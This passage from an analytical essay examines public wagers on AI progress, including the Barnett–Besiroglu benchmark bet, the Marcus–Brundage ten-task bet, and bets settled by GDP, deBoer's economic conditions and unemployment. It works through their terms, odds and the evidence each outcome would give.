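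In early 2025, more than a year after Barnett and Besiroglu had conceded, traders on Manifold's market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still gave them an 8% chance of winning. Barnett had commented there that he might still win if people stopped publishing results on the benchmarks he had chosen.

The robot condition is much closer to being met than it was in 2022. In January 2026, just after the first deadline, the company Figure released a video of a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. The robot performed 61 actions in four minutes without human help, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. It put the clean dishes into cabinets and drawers, as the bet required. But the dishes were plastic, and Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts. Under the bet's terms, a video or report without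 malfunction rates does not count.

A robot would need about 300 faultless runs in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate was below 1%. At four minutes each, that is 20 hours of dishes, which a company could film if its robot were good enough. Figure's later results suggest that its robots weren't. In trials that the company published in September 2026, they completed 56% of tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Those tasks were tidying, folding towels and making beds, and failing to finish one is a different kind of error from breaking a plate, but 56% is far below 99%.

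Tesla's collision figures can't be compared directly with the bet's threshold, because the bet counted every major mistake that a human driver had to prevent. According to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, the company's cars travelled about 6 million miles per major collision over twelve months with supervised self-driving software switched on, which is 60 times the threshold. But each car had a driver ready to take over, and if the driver braked in time, Tesla had no collision to report.

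Driverless cars avoid this problem. By 18 October 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had covered 5 million kilometres without an injury or an airbag deployment, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), a Russian news article on the company's first robotaxi safety report. At one major mistake per 100,000 miles, cars would make about 31 over that distance. The bet's definition included gross traffic violations and failures to reach the destination, so a fleet could make all 31 without hurting anyone. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critical newsletter, Motorhead (2026) counts five interventions by remote operators in federal crash reports.

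The terms also required a car that could drive between any two legal locations in the United States in all normal driving conditions. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Tesla's paid service ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in six cities. Tesla claimed 10 million robotaxi miles in December, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that these may include supervised trips.

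In 2022 a commenter asked Barnett and Besiroglu to accept any self-driving service, because the big advances might come from a company such as Waymo. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* reports Waymo's claim that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by July 2026. Waymo would still have had to meet the requirement that the cars can drive anywhere, but Barnett and Besiroglu made the condition partly a bet on one company by naming it.

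### What the loss implied

In December 2022, Barnett posted *Updating my AI timelines*, which gave a median of 2047 and a mode of about 2035 for transformative AI. He defined this as the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or something equally significant. After he conceded the bet, a reader told him that his forecast was now too late. The reader argued that the bet was supposed to test the claim that dangerous AI might be three to seven years away, so Barnett, having lost, should accept that claim and expect such AI between 2025 and 2029.

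Barnett answered that people use "AGI" for very different things. If it meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. If it meant radically transforming the human condition, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047. Regulation or war could delay the transformation long after the software became impressive. Without such delays, and if he wasn't fundamentally wrong about AI, he leaned towards a date before 2039.

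There is a good case that he was consistent. He wrote about the gap between benchmarks and the economy in April 2022, long before he conceded, so he didn't invent it to excuse the loss. He also said then that he expected to lose the 2030 bet. He later moved his forecast for transformation from about half a century away to about a quarter of a century, though his stated reasons had more to do with using ChatGPT and building his own forecasting model than with the bet.

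The reader's inference was also too strong. A loss for the slow side couldn't prove that dangerous AI was coming by 2029, although a win could have nearly refuted it. Suppose someone gives that claim a 30% chance. They think the chance of at least two of the seven events happening by 2026 is 95% if the claim is true and 50% if it's false. Seeing at least two events would raise their estimate from 30% to 45%, and seeing fewer would lower it to 4%.

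On the other reading, Barnett's distinction made the bet meaningless. He and Besiroglu had explicitly bet against the idea of being in the "crunch-time section" of short timelines, and he had defended the seven tasks as very easy for any AI within a few steps of AGI. Had they won, many readers would have taken it as evidence against short timelines. If a loss counts only against the choice of benchmarks, the bet could change opinions about timelines in only one direction. Christiano had written down in advance how much an Olympiad gold would change his own forecasts. Barnett and Besiroglu published no such figures, so nobody could check whether Barnett had changed his views enough.

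Barnett's 2047 median was compatible with losing the bet, but it didn't answer the claim that had provoked it, because the fire-alarm post was about dangerous capabilities, not economic growth. Barnett wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that AI could be competent, general and dangerous well before it produced 30% growth, so someone could accept his 2047 date and also accept a 30% chance of dangerous AI by 2029. The bet would also have been weak evidence about that 30% chance. If someone who held that view thought two events were 60% likely in the dangerous scenario and 50% likely otherwise, two events would have raised the 30% only to 34%, and fewer than two would have lowered it only to 26%.

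Barnett later took the other side of the argument. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* presents him as the advocate of short timelines, with a median of roughly 2035 to 2040 for US growth above 5% a year, compared with 2055 to 2060 for Ege Erdil. These dates don't show how far his views had moved since 2022, because 5% growth in one country is a far lower bar than 30% growth worldwide.

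## Tasks decided by judges: the Marcus and Brundage bet

Barnett and Besiroglu lost partly because the benchmarks they chose were easier than their reputations suggested. Bettors can instead describe tasks and have people judge whether an AI can do them. Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI, made this kind of bet on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October.

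Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. They took the tasks from lists Marcus had already published and left out physical ones, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The last column marks the tasks Marcus included in a 2022 offer to Elon Musk.

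| Task | Level | In the 2022 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarize it accurately | Ordinary adult | Yes |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Yes |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications | Ordinary adult | No |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | No |
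| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | No |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert | Expert | Yes |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Most proficient humans | No |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Most proficient humans | No |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Most proficient humans | No |
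| Convert proofs from mathematical papers into a form that a computer can check | Most proficient humans | Yes |

Both men have promised to donate their money whoever wins, so the bet only decides who chooses the charity. The odds are still 10:1, but the stakes are smaller than they look. If each man thinks a dollar does 80% as much good at the other's charity as at his own, Brundage is risking the equivalent of $4,000 to gain the equivalent of $400.

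### What eight out of ten requires

Brundage puts up $20,000 of a $22,000 pot, so he can expect to gain only if he is more than about 91% confident that AI will succeed. MacAskill, betting at 4:1, doesn't need to be as confident in his side.

The terms allow AI to fail two tasks, so it must complete at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks even if it completes all the others. If it fails to convert proofs, it must complete two of the three. A reader commented that these three tasks were "verging on 'super' intelligence" and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

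If each of the ten tasks had an independent 80% chance, Brundage would win about 68% of the time. He would need an 89% chance on each task to break even. A common cause behind the events tended to hurt the fast side in the Barnett and Besiroglu bet, but here it could help Brundage. If AI did either all ten tasks or none, an 80% chance on each would give him an 80% chance of winning.

The tasks differ so much in difficulty that a single average is misleading. If the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks each have a 50% chance and the other seven each have a 95% chance, all independent, Brundage wins 74% of the time, well short of 91%. Even if the other seven were certain, he would need a 55% chance on each of the hardest three to reach 91%.

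### The offers to Musk

Marcus had set a much lower bar in 2022. Musk had tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) lists five tasks that Marcus compiled with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Four reappear in the Brundage bet, and the fifth was to work as a competent cook in any kitchen. For Musk to win, AI had to manage three of the five.

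Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and others raised the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on the foundation's site. Musk had not replied by the time Wadhwa and Marcus published their article.

If AI had an independent 80% chance of completing each task, it would manage at least three out of five 94% of the time, but at least eight out of ten only 68% of the time. Forecasters saw a similar difference. In early January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On a related question, they gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, which would have lost him a bet much like the one he had offered Musk.

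Marcus was answering a different claim, though he might be accused of moving the goalposts. Brundage was predicting more than AGI by 2029. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his forecast of "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". It is fair to hold that forecast to a high standard, but doing so makes the bet a poor test of Marcus's own scepticism, because AI could exceed everything he expected in 2022 and still complete fewer than eight tasks.

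Marcus challenged Musk again in 2024, after Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Musk's prediction would have been hard to judge without a list of tasks. Taylor grades it "mostly false" but adds that current AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate.

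### What each result would show

Suppose that by the end of 2027, AI can do every task on the list except the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel ones. Marcus would win, because AI could do only seven of the tasks. But AI would also have done four of the five tasks from 2022 before the date Musk had named, so Marcus would have lost that earlier bet if Musk had accepted it.

Other sceptics would also have been badly wrong if AI had done seven of the tasks. One reader of the terms wrote that there was "no way" language models could perform any of them to the required standard. That reader would have backed the winner despite being wrong about AI. Another asked to join Marcus's side and was willing to lower the threshold to seven or even six, and would have lost money at either threshold.

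A count of seven can even be strong evidence for the losing side. Suppose one person gives each task an 89% chance of success, a sceptic gives each a 30% chance, and both treat the tasks as independent. The first person then gives exactly seven successes a 7.1% chance and the sceptic gives it 0.9%, so the result favours the first person by nearly 8 to 1. The real ratio would be lower because the tasks share causes, but it would probably still favour the first person.

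Brundage would also lose if AI completed the eighth task in mid-2028. He could hardly complain about the deadline, because someone who gives an event at least a 91% chance by the end of 2027 has at most 9% left for later dates. By the crossing-date rule, the end of 2027 is therefore close to the best deadline for testing his confidence against a sceptic's doubt. Losing by six months would show that he had been too sure, not that progress was slow. A sceptic who had expected the eighth task in the 2040s would have been further off about the date.

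We should learn a lot about Brundage from the result. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* gave him a 14.5% chance of winning. If he wins, he will have given the outcome at least 6 times the probability that the Metaculus forecasters did. If he loses, they will have given it at least 9 times the probability that he did. These figures assume that Brundage's odds reflect what he believes. That is less certain because the money goes to charity and both men describe the bet as a contribution to public discussion, though they also say that the odds reflect his "strong confidence".

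The odds reveal much less about Marcus. At 10:1, he could expect to gain as long as he thought AI's chance of success was below 91%. He and Brundage later added a note saying that the odds don't indicate a lack of confidence on his part and that readers shouldn't infer his beliefs from them. If he had thought the chance was only 1%, he would have been willing to bet at even odds, but he would still have had no reason to turn down better ones.

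Marcus's other forecasts are a better guide. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he predicts that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. He and Brundage agreed that AI completing eight tasks would be "strong evidence" that it had become general, so a win for Brundage would also count against that prediction.

Marcus could lose the bet and still deny that AGI had arrived. In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that task-level performance "is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence". This doesn't strictly contradict the bet, since evidence can be strong without being sufficient. They were also mainly objecting to success on well-known benchmarks as evidence, whereas the bet involves films and games that the AI hasn't seen before. But the bet is still a list of ten tasks, so someone who shares their view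 could say that meeting its terms doesn't settle whether an AI has general intelligence.

### What the judges have to decide

A panel of judges will settle the bet, and can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. Marcus and Brundage must agree on the judges, but the terms don't name any. If the two men wait until 2028 to choose, each will know what AI has done and can hold out for judges who seem likely to favour him. Marcus and Brundage would do better to choose the panel well before the deadline.

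Brundage has to be confident about the judges as well as about AI. If he thinks AI has a 95% chance of being able to do eight tasks, and the judges have a 95% chance of agreeing when it can, his chance of winning through a correct verdict is 90%, just below his break-even point.

The judges have to decide whether each task was technically feasible by the end of 2027 at a modest cost, with a suggested budget of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They don't need to see a public demonstration of every task, so one with no commercial value doesn't count as a failure just because no company tried it. This avoids a weakness of the Barnett and Besiroglu bet, which the side betting on slow progress might have won if people had stopped publishing benchmark results.

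But the judges may have to guess what would have happened if someone had tried to do a task with AI. Nobody is likely to spend $1 million on an Oscar-calibre screenplay to decide which charity gets $22,000. The judges would have to extrapolate from cheaper attempts, and people who disagree about AI will probably disagree about how to do that.

The feasibility clause also makes the deadline less exact. If someone does the eighth task in spring 2028 with a model that existed in 2027 and a few weeks of extra work, the judges could reasonably conclude that it had been feasible in time, but if the task needs a model built in 2028, Brundage has lost.

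The judges must also decide how general the AI is. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. Some tailoring to a task is allowed, because people don't write great screenplays without ever having seen a film, but a system designed entirely for one task is too specialized. One reader suggested that a program like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, could meet the Nobel condition, since its developers had just won the prize. It probably wouldn't meet the rule against specialized systems, or the requirement that AI make the discovery with little or no human involvement.

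Readers of Marcus and Brundage found more gaps. One pointed out that the terms don't cover repeatability, so a company could present a single legal brief that happened to contain no invented cases. The verdict could depend on how many briefs the judge asks for. An AI that invents a case in one brief out of a hundred has an 82% chance of writing 20 briefs without inventing a case, and a 37% chance of writing 100.

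Another reader complained that 10,000 lines of code is a measure of length and a poor measure of difficulty. An operating system kernel is much harder to write than a copy of a blogging site, and some programming languages fit far more logic into each line than others.

Even the film task involves judgement. A reader asked what an AI should say about disputed points, such as whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife. Marcus, who stressed that he isn't a judge, replied that he would accept "hard to say" followed by considerations on each side if the filmmaker had left the point ambiguous. Another reader thought the film made the murder clear and that an AI which missed it was "certainly not AGI". An answer of "hard to say" might therefore satisfy Marcus but not this reader.

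### The two amendments

Marcus and Brundage have since tightened two of the tasks. The biographies and obituaries must now match New York Times obituaries in length and quality. This gives the judges something to compare them with, though the judges still have to decide what counts as equal quality.

The mathematics task changed more. It originally covered arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, which could rely on results that nobody had yet put into formal language. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, he and Ernest Davis discussed an easier version. The AI will now face 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Their proofs will rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries or can be connected to those libraries with a limited amount of further reading. Marcus and Brundage haven't yet said how many pages that can be.

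The papers are now easier, but the AI has to convert all 20 correctly. If it succeeds on 95% of such papers, it has only a 36% chance of passing. It would need to succeed on nearly 97% to have a 50% chance. If its developers can try again with new papers each time, an AI with the 95% success rate has a 74% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The bet therefore needs a limit on attempts, or a judge willing to set one, even if the pass mark is precise.

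### Judges or mechanical rules

Good judges can prevent the absurd results that fixed rules sometimes produce. They could reject broken programs that pass the APPS benchmark's lax tests. They could also ignore an irrelevant technicality, like the open-source condition in one of the Olympiad markets.

Nobody can work out in advance what the judges will decide. Once Christiano explained his Olympiad terms, traders could at least check an AI's score and the time it took. People who bet on Marcus or Brundage are partly betting on what an unnamed panel will consider worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The problem is worse for the Nobel task, because scientists can take years to learn whether a discovery has changed their field, and the panel will probably have only months.

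The panel could set the number of briefs, games and programs before testing begins, as the mathematics amendment does for papers, and use its own judgment on literary quality. A reader proposed a blind test in which judges read unfamiliar books or screenplays and an AI passes if they group its work with the human award winners. This would stop judges from marking a book down because a machine wrote it. They would still need to read several of the AI's books to rule out luck.

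The panel should also publish its verdict on every task. Marcus wins whether AI can do seven tasks or none, and those two outcomes would imply very different rates of AI progress.

### Where the tasks stand

The day after the bet, Marcus predicted with high confidence in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. A year later he judged 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions correct, including this one. Taylor also graded it correct, saying that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but not any four of the ten.

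The prediction was a weak test of the disagreement with Brundage, since someone who expected eight tasks by the end of 2027 could easily have expected four or fewer by the end of 2025. One of Marcus's readers made this point by rewriting the prediction as an optimist's claim that a single system might solve up to four of the tasks that year. The prediction did separate Marcus from some traders, who in September 2025 put the chance that an AI would solve more than four in 2025 at 28%, in a market listed on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. If Marcus's high confidence meant 95%, his success favours his forecast over theirs by 1.3 to 1.

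Marcus's own grading shows how much discretion the judges will have. Marcus, who compiled most of the list, wrote that no system had solved more than four tasks "(or maybe any)". If he can't say whether the count is zero or four, a panel could easily disagree about whether it is seven or eight.

Metaculus forecasters put Brundage's chance of winning at 17% in early January 2025 and 14.5% in November, so they evidently didn't think that year's progress had brought AI much closer to completing eight tasks.

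AI has since improved quickly at mathematics. In March 2025, Litt started a social media thread mocking inflated predictions about AI, which led to a bet with Tamay Besiroglu. According to Taylor, Besiroglu bet that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. This bet also combined a judgement of quality with a cost limit. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded, more than three years before the deadline.

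Litt's concession makes it more likely that AI will pass the mathematics task he helped revise, although writing a new paper and converting 20 existing ones without a mistake are different skills. The concession has less bearing on whether AI can write a prize-winning book or screenplay.

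## Bets settled by economic statistics

Bettors can settle a bet with a government statistic, such as US unemployment or GDP, instead of asking a panel to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-calibre book. Neither side controls these figures, and the agencies will keep publishing them whether or not anyone tests an AI.

The drawback is that such a bet depends on more than AI. Before a new ability can raise national output, regulators have to allow it and companies have to adopt it, and the gain has to be large enough to stand out from the ordinary business cycle. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AI able to do most work will exist by 2031, a 50% chance that companies will then put it to wide use within two years, and a 60% chance that growth will jump past 15% if they do. That person should put the chance of such a jump at 60% × 50% × 60%, or 18%, and turn down MacAskill's side of the growth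 bet at 4:1.

An onlooker also learns less about AI from the result. If growth never jumps, the same person's probability that the AI existed falls only from 60% to 51%.

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten calls part of this delay the "diffusion gap", which he defines as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. The gap could be short if AI is very good at organizing its own adoption, or long if regulation blocks adoption. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years.

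Economists disagree about how much these obstacles matter. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. They conclude that these arguments do not decisively rule it out, and that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make growth about ten times faster. Another common argument appeals to Baumol effects, in which the activities AI can't speed up take a larger share of spending as other goods get cheaper, and so hold back the whole economy. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations in which these effects were weaker than its researchers had expected. Adding other obstacles, such as labour-market frictions and nervous investors, also slowed growth less than they had expected. Epoch AI describes these findings as qualitative, however, and someone could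 accept them all and still doubt that the jump will come by 2033.

### The growth bet, clause by clause

MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if US real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its previous peak. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* defines the previous peak as the highest quarterly figure from at least one year earlier. As long as GDP per person keeps rising, the bet therefore requires growth of at least 15% over the past year.

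The difference appears after a recession. If output per person fell from 100 to 88 and then recovered to 102 within a year, it would have grown 16% that year but be only 2% above the old peak. Moll posted this clause the day after he proposed the bet, and it prevents the fast side from winning because of an ordinary recovery. It could also exclude real AI growth that began in a slump. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and AI then raised it to 112 in a year, it would have grown 24% but be only 12% above the peak, and the fast side would need more growth to win.

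MacAskill posted the clause that only human beings count as population. If official statistics began to count AI systems as people, and there were as many of them as humans, total output would have to grow by 130% for official output per person to rise by 15%. The clause removes that risk for the fast side, but output per person could still rise by 15% without any growth in output if the human population fell by 13%.

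The rules on timing also slightly favour the side betting on fast growth. The bet settles as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a qualifying figure, and later revisions can't reopen it. MacAskill would therefore win on a first estimate of 16%, even if the Bureau later cut it to 13%. If the Bureau instead published 13% for a quarter in 2030 and raised it to 16% a year later, the bet would still be open and he would win when the revision was published.

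If the first estimate is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the Bureau's third estimate of that quarter. This protects both sides from small early errors, but the parties don't wait if the first estimate falls just outside that range. If the first estimate for the last quarter of 2033 is 14.4%, the slow side wins at once, even if the third estimate turns out to be 15.1%.

The table shows who would win on five invented paths for the economy.

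| Path from the end of 2026 | Output per person at the end of 2033 (2026 = 100) | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth every year | 115 | Slow side |
| 2% growth, except a 12% fall in 2029 and a 16% rise in 2030 | 113 | Slow side |
| 4.5% growth every year | 136 | Slow side |
| 10% growth every year | 195 | Slow side |
| 2% growth until the end of 2032, then 16% in 2033 | 131 | Fast side |

MacAskill wins only if about seven years' worth of ordinary growth happens in a single year. He could therefore win even if output per person grew by less than a third by 2033, and he would lose to Moll even if it nearly doubled, if no single year was fast enough.

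### Growth that would astonish economists and still lose

Moll chose the bet to answer some very large claims about growth from AI. He and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who says AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. They also cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which discusses growth of 30% a year or more, and a tweet in which the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for the economy to double within a year in the 2030s. Moll and Imas think even 4–5% growth would be massive.

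Aschenbrenner and Douglas describe growth that would easily win the bet. Most of Amodei's range would fall short, because even 14% a year, enough to multiply output per person by two and a half in seven years, is below the threshold. So someone who fully agreed with him about AI's economic effects could sensibly bet on Moll's side.

Steady growth of 10% would surprise most economists, including many who would have backed Moll. Suppose an optimist gives a 25% chance that growth will reach 15% in its fastest year by 2033, a 35% chance that it will peak between 5% and 15%, and a 40% chance that it will peak lower. A sceptic gives the same outcomes 5%, 10% and 85%. If growth peaks at 10%, the sceptic wins the bet because growth never reached 15%. That result is about 1.3 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under the optimist's, but a peak between 5% and 15% is 3.5 times as likely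 under the optimist's.

The two sides could fix this by splitting the stake between thresholds of 5%, 10% and 15%, as they could split it between several deadlines. Each threshold would need different odds, since 4:1 against 5% growth would be a much better deal for the fast side. The actual bet has only one threshold. It had produced no evidence by early October 2026, because the Bureau had not yet published figures for the quarter in which the parties signed.

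### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (February 2026), deBoer complained that people who expect AI to change everything had shifted the burden of proof onto sceptics. He offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" three years later, arguing that "tomorrow will be mostly like today" is always the safest assumption.

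DeBoer wins only if all 17 of his conditions hold on 14 February 2029. He and Alexander never agreed on the bet, but traders can bet on each condition in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal" in each of the following*. The last column gives the range of market prices in spring 2026.

| Area | What must hold | Price of each condition |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment is at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labour force; no occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71–89% |
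| Output | Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; labour productivity has not grown by over 8% in any year or 20% in three | 78–86% |
| Prices and shares | Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18%; the S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its starting level | 87–89% |
| Companies | The median Fortune 500 profit margin is 2–35%; the five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value | 88–91% |
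| Office work | Employment in professional and business services is down by at most 35%, and in five named professions by at most 45%; real median pay in computer and mathematical jobs is down by at most 60%; graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high school education | 85–92% |
| Inequality | The Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, is below 0.60; the top 1% receive under 35% of income; the top 0.1% own under 30% of wealth; median household income has not fallen by over 40% relative to the mean | 85–92% |

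Many of these limits are extremely loose. DeBoer explained in a comment on Kling's post that unemployment had reached about 15% a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He had found it hard to set limits that a similar disaster wouldn't break. But loose limits also mean that he could win even if the economy had changed drastically. A trader on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* pointed out that growth just below the GDP ceiling would be unprecedented, which would support Alexander's view of AI even though deBoer would win the bet.

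The productivity condition partly answers this objection. If productivity rises by no more than 20% over three years, GDP can rise by 35% only if people work 12.5% more hours. DeBoer would therefore usually lose on productivity long before GDP reached its ceiling. The 8% limit for a single year also makes his bet much stricter about growth than Moll's. If the economy grew by 10% in 2027 while hours stayed the same, deBoer would lose and Moll would still be on course to win.

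The weakest condition concerns occupational categories in US Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The Bureau sorts jobs into 23 major groups and about 800 detailed occupations, and deBoer didn't specify which he meant. One trader noted that the largest change the Bureau expects in any major group between 2024 and 2034 is a 12.4% rise, so it would be extraordinary for one to lose half its jobs in three years. Another thought that interpreters and translators, a detailed occupation, were already very vulnerable. Kling warned that a tiny sub-category could shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000.

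Testing hundreds of small categories at once makes it likely that deBoer would lose by chance. If each of 800 occupations had a one in a thousand chance of halving within three years for ordinary reasons, there would be a 55% chance of at least one halving. With 23 major groups, the chance would be 2%. The forum user zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, sided with deBoer on every condition except this one. DeBoer could have fixed the condition by counting only categories that start with at least a million jobs.

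### Alexander's counter-offer

Alexander replied that his median for AGI was "more like early 2030s" and that effects this profound might take a few more years. According to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he was willing to make the same bet for 2036.

TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), an interview summary, reports that deBoer saw this as a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes an extravagant claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged. DeBoer had called Alexander "a signatory of the AGI 2027 thing", meaning *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write in which AI surpasses people in 2027.

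The complaint would be fair if Alexander had thought upheaval by early 2029 was more likely than not, but the dates he stated imply that he didn't. For an even-odds bet to favor him, he would have needed more than a 50% chance that at least one condition would fail by early 2029, which is before his median date for AGI and even further ahead of when he expected its economic effects. He also expected adoption to lag behind capability. Even if AI that could do 90% of knowledge work had existed on the day deBoer offered the bet, Alexander would have given only a 25% chance that it would be doing half of those jobs three years later.

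The end of 2036 is close to his median for large economic effects, so it is about the earliest deadline at which he should accept even odds. But DeBoer would have to widen most of his limits before he could accept "the same bet" with ten years to run. Ordinary growth averaging 3.1% a year would take GDP past the 35% ceiling, share prices could pass theirs by rising 12.5% a year, and an occupation would have ten years to lose half its jobs.

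Kling's forecast shows how much the deadline matters. Setting aside the problem of small job categories, he gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years, but thought that many or all of the benchmarks would be breached within six or eight years. On that same forecast, he would take deBoer's side of an even bet for 2029 and Alexander's for 2034.

### Why the prices don't multiply

One commenter on the Manifold page for the separate conditions treated each as about 90% likely and calculated that all 17 would hold with probability 0.9^17, or 17%, if they were independent. Multiplying the actual prices gives 8%. Yet traders betting on whether all 17 would hold put the chance at about 60% in February 2026.

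Most of the gap can come from correlation. A single upheaval, whether caused by AI or by a financial crisis, would probably break several conditions together, and in a quiet three years nearly all of them would hold. Suppose there is an 80% chance of quiet years, in which each condition has a 98.5% chance of holding independently, and a 20% chance of upheaval, in which each has a 55% chance. Each condition then has a 90% chance overall. All 17 hold in 77% of the quiet cases and almost none of the others, so the joint chance is

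0.8 × 77% = 62%,

which is close to the market price. Correlation helps deBoer here because it packs the failures into fewer possible futures, and he loses only once however many conditions fail.

Even if the conditions are correlated, the chance that all of them are met can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was the job categories condition at 71%. So 60% is compatible with the separate prices, though it implies that the conditions would often fail together.

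The separate prices may also be too low. One trader thought that every condition except the one on job categories had at most a one in a thousand chance of failing. If that is right, and the job categories condition has a 71% chance of holding, the chance that all the conditions hold is 70% even if they are independent. Traders on a play-money site have little reason to push a price from 92% to 99.9% for a small gain three years later. We can't tell from the market price whether deBoer is more likely to lose because of a broad upheaval or because of an ambiguous phrase about jobs.

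### Feast or famine

Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is unsure whether the change will be good or bad. His bet with Caplan covers both possibilities. According to Caplan, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if inflation-adjusted world output in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000.

The odds imply a probability of 16.7% for the two outcomes together. Someone who gave a quadrupling a 10% chance and a halving an 8% chance would expect to gain by taking Karnofsky's side, despite thinking both unlikely. The bet is a sensible way to back the view that something extreme will happen, but a win wouldn't by itself show that Karnofsky had foreseen which extreme it would be. The literal terms also don't require AI to be the cause, so a nuclear war that halved world output would count.

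World output must grow by an average of 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. Unlike MacAskill's side, Karnofsky doesn't need any one year of exceptional growth. If output grew by 10% a year from 2027, he would win in about 2041. He would still lose if output fell just short of quadrupling, and one reader joked that it might stop at 3.99 times its starting level.

Caplan and Karnofsky also tried not to depend on official definitions. Caplan will judge output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and Karnofsky needs only to have met the condition plausibly. Caplan would count production by independent AI systems in space even if no human bought or used what they built. This brings back the discretion that official statistics were supposed to remove, and Caplan is judging a bet he is party to. He has named three people to replace him if he dies or becomes incapacitated. The stakes would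 then be void, but there would still be an official winner.

Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders found another way to cover output that GDP might miss. In their bet, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if either inflation-adjusted world output or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by 1 January 2043. A huge build-up of machines would use energy even if statisticians couldn't price what the machines made. Like the growth bet, this one excludes recoveries from a slump.

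DeBoer, Moll, Sanders and Caplan are all on the slow side, but the same boom could make some of them win and others lose. If output grew by 10% a year in both the United States and the world from 2027, hours worked stayed the same and energy use never jumped by 30%, deBoer would have lost his proposed bet in 2029 and Caplan would lose to Karnofsky. Moll and Sanders would win their bets.

### Unemployment and revenue

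A bet on unemployment is closer to what most people fear from AI, but recessions affect it more. In the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Vasco Grilo and David Manheim worked out terms for one. Grilo pays Manheim $2,000 if US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027, and otherwise Manheim pays Grilo $1,000. The rate averaged 4.0% in 2024, so the odds imply a one in three chance that it will more than double.

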